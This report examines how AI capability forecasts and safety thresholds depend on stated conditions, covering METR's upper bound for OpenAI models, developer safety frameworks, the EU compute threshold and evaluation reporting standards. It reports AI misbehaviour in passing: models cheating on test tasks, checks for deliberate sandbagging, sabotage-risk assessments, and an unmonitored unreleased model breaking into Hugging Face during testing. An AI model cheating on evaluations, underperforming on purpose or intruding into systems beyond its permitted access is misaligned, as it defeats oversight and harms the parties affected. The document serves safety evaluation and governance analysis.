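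The survey respondents made much the same errors as the statistical method, overestimating progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimating it on Cybench. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development by the AI Futures Project, also overestimated progress on programming. It predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025, but the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives the actual figure as 74.5%. Agreement between forecasters is weak evidence when they are all working from the same steep trend.

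### METR's upper bound for OpenAI

A safety assessment may need a forecast of how far capabilities could plausibly advance, rather than of the most likely outcome. METR took this approach in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (November 2025). It asked how long the time horizon of OpenAI's models could plausibly become within six months, and whether a model with that horizon could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or keep itself running without human control.

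GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. METR extended the trend in three steps:

1. It repeatedly resampled its data. Each sample gave one estimate of the model's horizon and one estimate of how fast OpenAI's horizons had grown in past years.
2. In each sample, it projected the horizon forward at that rate. It started the clock 60 days before the release, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use by then.
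3. For every future date, it took the value that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded.

For April 2026, this value was 13 hours and 25 minutes. OpenAI's horizon would have to double roughly every three months to reach it from the central estimate of 2 hours and 42 minutes, even with the 60-day head start. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours. It considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for the two dangers in question, partly because agents do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks.

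The bound has an explicit condition. It covers development without an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute, either of which could break the trend. METR also relied on information that only OpenAI had:

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training had not made the test results misleading | OpenAI had not suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
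| The model was not suddenly much better at deceiving testers | Its abilities fitted the trend in effective training compute, and its reasoning should be no harder to monitor than METR would expect |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI knew | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted them and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work or evidence | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work and kept some human oversight of security-critical functions |
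| The assumptions behind the 20-hour limit were reasonable | OpenAI provided confidential information about them |

METR did not verify these statements independently. It had chosen the 60-day head start before OpenAI told it anything on the subject, and the confidential information later made it more confident in the 20-hour limit. OpenAI also had to approve the publication. Both sides understood this review as a check for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

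### Checks on the starting point

Any error in the starting horizon carries over into the bound, so METR looked for ways it might have underestimated the model. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw little benefit beyond five million. The estimated horizon with OpenAI's own Codex harness was under an hour, much shorter than with METR's, though the task sets were not identical.

Two other checks lengthened the horizon. Removing seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours and 28 minutes. Counting successful cheating as success raised it to about 3 hours and 50 minutes. Both changes together raised it to about 5 hours and 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.

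METR published these checks for the current model but not for the projection. If the bound grows in proportion to the starting horizon, removing the faulty tasks would raise the bound from 13 hours and 25 minutes to about 17 hours. Making both changes would raise it to about 26 hours, beyond the 20-hour limit. METR had good reason to reject the 26-hour figure, because it depends on giving the model credit for cheating. Still, whether the bound stayed under 20 hours depended on the scoring rule as well as on the trend.

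METR also looked for *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance in a test. Reviewers and a monitoring model examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign of it. In an earlier test, the same type of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. METR acknowledged that its evidence was weak and that the tested model could probably detect that it was being tested.

Finally, METR checked whether its tasks could measure longer horizons. It constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best result of any tested agent on each task. This composite agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours and 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The 13-hour bound was therefore close to the longest horizon METR could be sure its tasks would measure.

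### What METR measured afterwards

By April 2026, METR had published horizons for three newer OpenAI models, all on the larger task suite:

| OpenAI model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 3 hours 57 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 hours 30 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 hours 42 minutes |

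The longest of these horizons is about half the bound. The comparison is stricter than it should be, because METR calculated the bound with the old tasks. The horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose by 46% on the new ones. The same increase would raise the bound to nearly 20 hours, leaving the later models even further below it.

These results support the bound but do not confirm it, because METR's May 2026 list had no horizon for GPT-5.5 and the bound also covered models that OpenAI had not released. GPT-5.6 Sol gives some indication of those models' horizons, if OpenAI had a similar model in late April, 60 days before METR (2026) published its evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, just inside the original bound, under METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure. That rule is the right one for grading this forecast because METR used it to calculate the bound.

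METR estimated the growth rate from OpenAI's models alone and asked only what OpenAI might develop, so other developers' models do not count against the forecast. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was above the bound, but the March correction brought it below. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed in April with a horizon of probably at least 16 hours. Because the report also discusses what "AI systems" would be able to do in the next six months, a reader might have applied the bound to the whole industry, and would have been wrong within that time.

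### Scoring a forecast with a condition

A common way to score a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that some model will pass a test this year if its developer at least triples its training compute. If the developer does so, the forecast scores 0.04 if the model passes and 0.64 if it fails. If the developer does not, the forecast gets no score.

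An upper bound needs a different scoring rule, because a very high bound would always hold. The *quantile score* penalises bounds for being too high as well as too low. For a bound that the outcome should exceed only 2.5% of the time, the penalty is 0.025 times the distance if the outcome falls below the bound, and 0.975 times the distance if it falls above. With an outcome of 6.6 hours, a bound of 13.4 hours gets a penalty of 0.17 and a bound of 100 hours gets 2.3. If the outcome had been 20 hours, the 13.4-hour bound would have got a penalty of 6.4. Judging whether a forecaster's bounds are too loose or too tight takes dozens of results, since only about one in 40 should exceed its bound.

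A condition is useful if it excludes cases the forecaster never meant to cover, but not if the forecaster can use it to excuse any miss. Suppose the forecast is that "no model will score above 70 this year, barring a breakthrough", and a model then scores 80. If the score alone counts as evidence of a breakthrough, no score could have proved the forecast wrong.

METR recognised this problem in its earlier work. Its report on GPT-5 covered "incremental" development, which it defined partly as an improvement no greater than the step from o3 to GPT-5. The forecast therefore would not have applied to a surprisingly capable successor. In the later report, METR called for definitions based on inputs, such as calendar time or growth in compute, to avoid this circularity.

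The condition "no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or compute scaleup" is better but still incomplete. Compute is measurable, so METR could have named a figure, such as four times the compute of the previous training run. A breakthrough is harder to define in advance, but an outside judge could at least decide, before seeing the new model's scores, whether one had occurred. METR did not need the exception, because the horizons it measured for OpenAI's models stayed below the bound.

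The forecaster should also say how likely the condition is. For example, a model might have a 5% chance of exceeding a bound if the trend holds and a 60% chance if it breaks. If there is a 20% chance that the trend breaks, the overall chance of exceeding the bound is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%. A reader who sees only the 5% will underestimate that chance by a factor of about three.

Some forecasts depend on a condition that nobody wrote down. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high by the end of 2025, and the median forecast was 40%. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework as a category. Epoch AI reports that the question went unresolved, so no forecast on it could be scored.

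### Two ways to condition a long-range forecast

Conditions matter even more for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the predicted dates vary widely and readers often compare them directly. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI will progress as fast as is technically feasible. Its review of *AI 2027* gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding as 2029, and Eli Lifland's as the early 2030s.

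The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, used a different condition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), namely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Given that condition, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for the forecasters.

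If one person held both median beliefs, they would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, so the year by which they thought AGI more likely than not to exist would be later than 2050. Leaving out "if AGI arrives before 2100" therefore makes the forecast sound earlier than it is.

The AI Futures condition also tends to produce earlier dates, in this case because it excludes delays from regulation, voluntary pauses and similar causes. Someone could agree with every technical judgement in the forecast and still expect a later date because they think governments or companies will slow development.

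The conditions also differ in how easy they are to check. If the panel agrees in 2040 that AGI exists, the institute's condition is met and its forecasters can be scored immediately. If AGI does not arrive, they have to wait until 2100 to learn that the dates were void. Nobody can observe how fast progress could have gone, so the AI Futures condition mainly protects the forecast against a late arrival, which could always be attributed to some delay. An early arrival would still count against the forecast.

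The forecasts concern different events as well as different conditions, so the gap between 2029 and 2050 is not a 21-year disagreement about the speed of technical progress. The institute requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is far more demanding than automating coding.

### A question that fixes the set-up

Short-range forecasting questions can state their conditions much more precisely. The forecasting website Metaculus listed questions that matched the AI Digest survey, including one on the best Cybench score by the end of 2025. A copy on the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, limits the test to the original 40 tasks, names the AI Digest as the source of the answer, and restricts which systems count. Results must come from Cybench's "unguided" setting, in which the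 model gets no list of subtasks.

The matching question on RE-Bench, *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7…*, also states the rule on tools. A system counts if it works within realistic deployment constraints and has no unfair advantage over the people who set the human baseline. Within those limits, it may use tools, scaffolding and other elicitation methods while it runs.

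These terms fix the tasks and the deadline, leave the model open, and limit the harness, elicitation and inference budget without specifying them exactly. Forecasters are therefore predicting the best score anyone will achieve within those limits, which includes predicting how hard companies will try and what they will publish. According to Epoch AI, many survey respondents underestimated the top Cybench score partly because they expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking skills.

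Precise terms in a forecast question help only if the result used to resolve it meets them. The RE-Bench question asked for the average score over seven tasks, but the organisers resolved it using Gemini 3 Pro's average of 1.13 on five, which put the answer in the 1.0 to 1.2 range. If the model had averaged less than 0.675 on the two missing tasks, its seven-task average would have been below 1.0, and a different answer would have been correct.

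## Capability thresholds in safety policies and law

While a forecaster who sets a bound too low gets a bad score, a developer who wrongly concludes that a model is below a capability threshold may release it or keep training it without the safeguards it needs.

The claim that a model is below a threshold is a claim about what it cannot do, so it needs an upper bound that covers every set-up an attacker might use. The bound also has to hold until the next test. If S is the measured score and T is the score that marks the threshold, the claim is roughly

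S + u + v < T

where u is the ability that testers failed to bring out, and v is what new tools, prompts or fine-tuning will add before anyone tests the model again. Testers can measure S but have to estimate u and v. Such gains don't simply add up in practice, but a claim that ignores them treats both as zero.

### What three developers commit to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each field, a model that reaches the *High* threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches *Critical* also needs them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, sets out thresholds with the company's plans and its recommendations for the industry. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024 and revised since, calls its thresholds Critical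 Capability Levels.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation and safeguards during tests | Most capable settings, best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that almost never refuses; fine-tuning if outsiders will get the weights | Publishes evaluations and results for each model covered; the main sections set no elicitation rules | Scaffolding and other additions, to resemble the systems people are likely to build with the model |
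| Attackers, for biological and chemical weapons | Novices with basic relevant training (High); experts (Critical) | People with a basic technical background; teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Groups with limited resources |
| Later enhancements | Treats any single result as a lower bound; follows new techniques and reassesses as needed | A risk report every three to six months; a separate analysis for a significantly more capable release | Alert thresholds that warn if a model might reach the critical level before the next evaluation |

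OpenAI describes the test set-up in the most detail. But if a model scores below preset levels on automated tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. OpenAI calls such results lower bounds on the model's ability, so the conclusion depends on the group's judgement of how much the tests missed.

The threshold definitions also contain conditions. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose 5% of novices could complete a task with the tools of 2021, 8% with those of 2023, and 12% with a new model. The new model would add seven percentage points over the 2021 baseline and four over the 2023 baseline.

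Inference cost can also be part of a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model that could do so only at 20 times the cost would not meet this test, but it might still meet the alternative test, which requires that AI progress has doubled in speed and that automation is a plausible cause.

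### Anthropic's move away from ruling thresholds out

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Measuring that distance had already proved difficult. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

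The same review found that the evaluations in one field had not been designed to establish the policy's safety buffer, a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic said its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain above 6 would also take a model past this buffer without any new training run, and Davidson and colleagues found several such enhancements.

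In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that it was becoming harder to be confident of this and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

The developer now has to show that the risk is low even if the model has the capability, which requires evidence about how the model behaves and how well the safeguards work, rather than an upper bound on its ability. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect later that month, goes further in this direction. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. Anthropic is more candid about the uncertainty in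 this version, but outsiders have fewer fixed conditions to check.

### When OpenAI could not rule out a threshold

A developer can also report that it does not know whether a model has reached a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model met the threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

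The tools matter because one of the OpenAI framework's two definitions of Critical refers to a "tool-augmented model", so a low score without tools would have left that definition untested.

A "cannot rule out" finding is useful only if the developer acts on it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did pause work on Astra. It also reports that, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

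OpenAI has since begun requiring monitoring for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The new system checks every token, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the compute bill. Constantin reports that OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in, so a claim that a model is below a threshold also has to be correct during development.

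### The assumptions in *Declare and Justify*

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. Testers rarely ask a model to cause real harm. They use *proxy tasks*, safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. For future models, they also look for *precursor capabilities*, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. The paper lists three assumptions about existing models and seven about future ones:

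| Assumption | What would make it fail | Can developers justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing models** | | |
| Testers have considered every route to harm | An attacker or the model finds another route | Perhaps for misuse by people; much harder for systems that act on their own |
| A model that fails the proxy task will fail the dangerous task | The model can do the dangerous task another way | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for autonomous systems |
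| Testers have elicited enough of the model's ability | They lack a technique, or the model underperforms on purpose | Perhaps for misuse, if testers have better access than attackers; unclear for autonomous systems |
| **Future models** | | |
| Testers have considered the next models' routes to harm | A new ability opens an unexpected route | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for autonomous systems |
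| The proxy tasks measure the precursors | The model has a precursor but fails its proxy task | As for existing models |
| The dangerous ability requires the precursors | It develops without them | Not rigorously at present |
| Testers have elicited the precursors | They lack a technique, or the model underperforms on purpose | As for existing models |
| The precursors appear early enough to give warning | Both abilities appear together, or between two tests | Not at present |
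| Forecasters track everything that raises capability | They miss a change in data, architecture or training | Possibly, if developers must report honestly |
| Forecasts from these inputs are accurate | A new algorithm breaks the trend | Not without a track record |

The assumption about early warning can fail even when precursors come first. Suppose a precursor appears at 10^25 FLOP of training compute and the dangerous ability at 3 × 10^25, and the developer runs tests each time compute has grown fourfold. A test at 0.9 × 10^25 finds neither, and the next one, at 3.6 × 10^25, finds both. More frequent tests would help in this case, but nobody knows in advance how large the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability will be.

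Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review how developers justify their assumptions. They argue that without adequate justification, nobody should draw conclusions about a model beyond the specific tests run on it. They also argue that development of high-risk systems should stop unless the assumptions very probably hold.

Requiring developers to declare their assumptions is much easier to accept than requiring them to stop when they can't justify those assumptions. According to the paper, developers cannot currently justify several of the assumptions for autonomous systems, so a strict regulator would have to halt any project that relied on them. People who think the danger is remote will consider this an unreasonable burden of proof, while people who think a single mistake could be catastrophic will consider it the purpose of the rule.

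Developers also disagree about what one company should do alone. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge developers' safety arguments, but it will not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if its competitors don't. It argues that if one company paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does commit to delaying development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained.

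Declaring assumptions is already possible, as METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed.

### How developers decide that a model is below a threshold

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, describes three kinds of assessment. The least demanding compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on relevant benchmarks, the developer may conclude that it is safe too. This takes days and is often enough for models well behind the frontier.

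If testers underestimated the danger of the older model, comparing a new model with it may lead them to underestimate the new one too, even if its scores are slightly lower. A new feature can also matter even if scores fall. The Frontier Model Forum says a model that can help with laboratory work in a new way, such as through images, may need a thorough assessment despite low scores on general benchmarks.

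For stronger models, developers can test whether the model removes a *bottleneck*, an ability that experts believe attackers must gain before they can cause serious harm. For example, if novices lack the laboratory skills they need and the model can't supply them, the bottleneck remains. These tests take a few days to a couple of weeks. Their results depend on the tools available, so a model that can't supply the missing ability today may be able to with tools released later. Two models used together might also supply an ability that neither can supply alone.

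Like the AI Security Institute, the Frontier Model Forum relates the amount of elicitation to the attackers' resources. It recommends testing versions of a model with fewer safety restrictions, because even attackers with few resources may bypass the restrictions. It also advises developers either to allow a margin for better techniques or to treat results as valid for a limited time. An expiry date limits how long v, the gain from later enhancements, can build up unnoticed, though it does not estimate v.

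The most realistic and most expensive method is to simulate a large part of an attack. For biological weapons, evaluators can ask novices to do harmless laboratory work that resembles the dangerous steps, and let only some of them use a model.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without help from language models. The tasks together modelled a laboratory process for producing a virus from its genetic material. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed the core workflow:

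| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

This is evidence that the models of the time did not help novices much. Those models did well on written biology tests, and a developer who relied only on such tests might have expected a much bigger difference. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the two groups differed greatly in skill at the start.

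The trial does not rule out a benefit from the models. With only nine successes in total, a simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with the models to 6 points better. The data are therefore consistent with the models nearly doubling the success rate, from 6.6% to 12%. The group with language models also had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. In Hong and colleagues' combined estimate, the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

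The result applies to mid-2025 models used by novices with the time and help they had. A newer model might give better instructions or recognise a mistake from a photograph, and more practised users might get more help from the same model. These two changes correspond to u and v in the inequality. The trial shows little about experts, who start with the laboratory skills that the novices lacked and might want help with a harder problem. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons both concern experts.

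Even for novices, the trial does not match OpenAI's High threshold exactly, because its comparison group used the 2025 internet, while the threshold's baseline is the tools available in 2021. The trial supports the claim that "mid-2025 models did not greatly increase novices' success on this workflow", but not the broader claim that "AI does not help people make biological weapons".

### The EU's compute threshold

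Trials like this are too slow and expensive for a regulator to use when deciding which of many new models to examine. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute instead. The threshold applies to *general-purpose models*, which can do a wide range of tasks. If a developer trains one with more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses *systemic risk*. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

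The presumption can be wrong in either direction. A developer may argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the limit, and the European Commission may designate a model below the limit as posing one.

The Act counts all computation intended to improve the model before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. By the formula C = 6ND, pre-training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens would use 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the limit of 10^25. If reinforcement learning added another 5%, the total would be 1.008 × 10^25, just over the limit.

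The count leaves out the compute that users spend running the model, as well as gains from prompts, tools and harnesses that need no extra training. It also doesn't account for how productively the developer used compute. If Epoch AI's rough estimate of the pre-training compute saved by reasoning methods is right, a model pre-trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP might do as well as an older type pre-trained with 3 × 10^25, but only the older type would exceed the limit.

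A similar gap exists for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues reviewed used less than 1% of that compute, yet some of it produced large gains. The original developer keeps its duties, but it may know little about what others have added.

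### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, covers how developers test models above the compute limit. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimizes the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities, including the risk that the model underperforms on purpose. They may vary inference compute, scaffolding, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. Their methods must at least match what realistic attackers could do and the set-ups people are expected to use.

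Signatories must also include a safety margin when they decide how much risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for inadequate elicitation and for capability improvements after the assessment, which correspond to u and v. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so two developers could both comply with the Code and reach different conclusions from the same score.

OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the Code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach.

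### Is training compute a good filter?

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that fixed compute thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones as data and training methods improve. Tools and additional inference compute can also raise a model's performance while adding little or nothing to its training compute. The growth of reasoning models since then has strengthened this criticism.

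In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend a more limited use of training compute, as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Compute suits this role because developers can estimate it before a run begins, regulators can measure it, and it is hard to reduce without losing capability. They do not think compute alone should determine which safeguards a model needs.

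The two positions are compatible on the second point, since neither treats a compute total as a measure of danger. They differ on how much a regulator can rely on a compute threshold to filter models. Catching a harmless model leads to an unnecessary evaluation, but if the threshold misses a dangerous one, nobody may be required to evaluate it. Such misses become more likely as developers get more capability from each unit of training compute. The Commission can lower the threshold, but it would then have to deal with many more harmless models.

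Some developers use similar filters. The Frontier Model Forum reports that they let models below a compute limit skip the full assessment, except for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences, which may need little compute to become dangerous in one field. To apply this exception, someone has to check a model's training data as well as its compute.

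## Reporting standards and the loss of conditions in circulation

Outsiders can check a developer's claim that a model is below a threshold only if the developer publishes how it tested the model. Developers usually publish this in a *model report*, or system card, released with the model. These reports vary widely in how much they reveal about the tests.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a common standard for reporting one kind of test, benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM has 28 criteria. Its authors wrote them with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum level of a criterion and a full point for meeting the fuller level. These criteria bear most directly on the conditions of a test:

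| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the score | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability | Which scores would show this and why, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, and whether they match the released one | An estimate of the difference in capability, if the developer tested only other versions |
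| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard the testers tried, or why they did not try |
| Elicitation | Prompting, sampling method, tools and scaffold | How testers designed the prompts, any fine-tuning data, limits on time or tokens, and sampling settings |
| Other set-ups | Results with different safeguards or tools, or a statement that nobody tested them | Summary statistics for each set-up, or a reason for not testing any |

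McCaslin and colleagues want elicitation details because the same model can get very different scores on the same task. A detailed account lets outsiders judge whether testers used good methods and matched the skills of realistic attackers, though outsiders still can't verify that the testers brought out everything the model can do. "We used custom fine-tuning" is too vague to support either judgment because it leaves out the data and the method.

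The safeguards criterion is useful because a model can score lower on dangerous knowledge when its safeguards are removed. In two of OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, the version with safeguards did better, possibly because removing them by fine-tuning had damaged the model's other abilities. Testing both versions helps evaluators avoid underestimating what the model can do.

A report can meet the minimum level for elicitation without stating the limits on time or tokens. This omission may do little harm on a test of short questions, but on long tasks those limits can determine whether a model succeeds at all.

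STREAM gives a model report credit only for information the report contains, so human experts' scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark don't count. This rule suits readers who will never look up the original paper. The standard grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could earn full marks for an honest description of a poor test.

### Three model reports compared with STREAM

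*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports that predate it, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the standard's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, which leaves 23 to compare. For 16 of these, at least one report met the minimum level, and for eight of the 16, at least one met the criterion in full. No report met the minimum level for the other seven.

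The reports met far fewer criteria for any single test. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19.

The reports often gave different details about the same test. All three included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work. Only the Gemini report gave confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that the other two included.

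Three of the absent items matter most for interpreting the results:

- **Example questions.** Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing one, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or planning.
- **Elicitation.** The reports gave some basic information, but too little to judge whether better methods would have raised the scores.
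- **Evidence that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but no report explained which combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating.

Reed and colleagues also show how a test format can hide progress. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one right answer per question, and both o1 and o3 scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must select every correct option. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. The easier format may have been close to its practical ceiling, though the two versions also used slightly different questions. OpenAI's report stated the format, but a reader would have needed to know about the harder version to see why the format mattered.

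Restoring a missing condition can introduce a new mismatch. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google DeepMind's chart, which then showed Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of the experts on three of six tests and roughly level on the others. But on the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than Gemini had. Reed and colleagues disclose this in the caption, which someone copying the chart could easily leave out.

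The study covers only one type of test in three reports, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Their overall impression was that reports were becoming more detailed.

### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two projects with nearly identical names extend the idea beyond weapons. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) presents a short summary designed for developers to publish with a model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) presents an online tool that collects published results and flags what is missing from them.

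| | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise one model's results in a standard format | Make results from many sources comparable and show gaps |
| Who fills them in | The developer | Mostly software, from existing databases |
| Main fields | Types of input and output, languages, benchmarks, metrics, prompting, safety tests, outside risk assessments | Details of the benchmark, model and test settings, and who reported the result |
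| Evidence of use | Three sample cards by the researchers; no user studies | A working tool covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks; favourable comments in interviews, with a usability study planned |

When Dhar and colleagues filled in the sample EvalCards, they could not establish the metric or the prompting method for any of 13 benchmark scores for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The developer of the open model Qwen3-4B advertised training in 119 languages but did not make clear which ones it had tested. The researchers identified 63 tested languages by looking up the benchmarks.

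The format needs work before developers adopt it. It has no separate field for the harness or the inference budget, though a footnote could include them. It also has only two prompting columns, one for plain questions and one for everything else. Dhar and colleagues put Gemini's scores in the second column because they did not know how Google had prompted the model. Readers could infer that Google used special prompts, when the correct entry is "unknown".

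Reuel and colleagues used their tool to measure how much information accompanies published scores. For 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on output tokens was missing from 95.6%. For agent benchmarks, no record included the limits on the run. The developer and an outside tester both had results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

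These figures describe the records in the tool, which come from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers. A developer may have stated a token limit in a long PDF, and nobody copied it into the database. All gaps also count equally toward the 96.5%. Epoch AI found no significant difference between several prompts and temperatures on short science questions, so an unreported temperature may matter little there. But an unreported harness could account for tens of points on ARC-AGI-3.

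Missing settings are most harmful when sources disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric for the same model. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. Chance probably explains some of these differences, because the threshold ignores sampling error. Without the settings, readers cannot tell which ones.

### Official guidance in 2026

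In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide for people who run automated benchmarks on language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepted comments until 31 March.

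The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on this draft in its July guide. Under the guide, evaluators should define what they are measuring and acknowledge any aspects they exclude. If they adjust prompts or scoring, they should record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. Scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

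The July guide does not cover how to interpret results. It refers evaluators to other sources, including the NIST draft, for scaffold design and other problems specific to agents.

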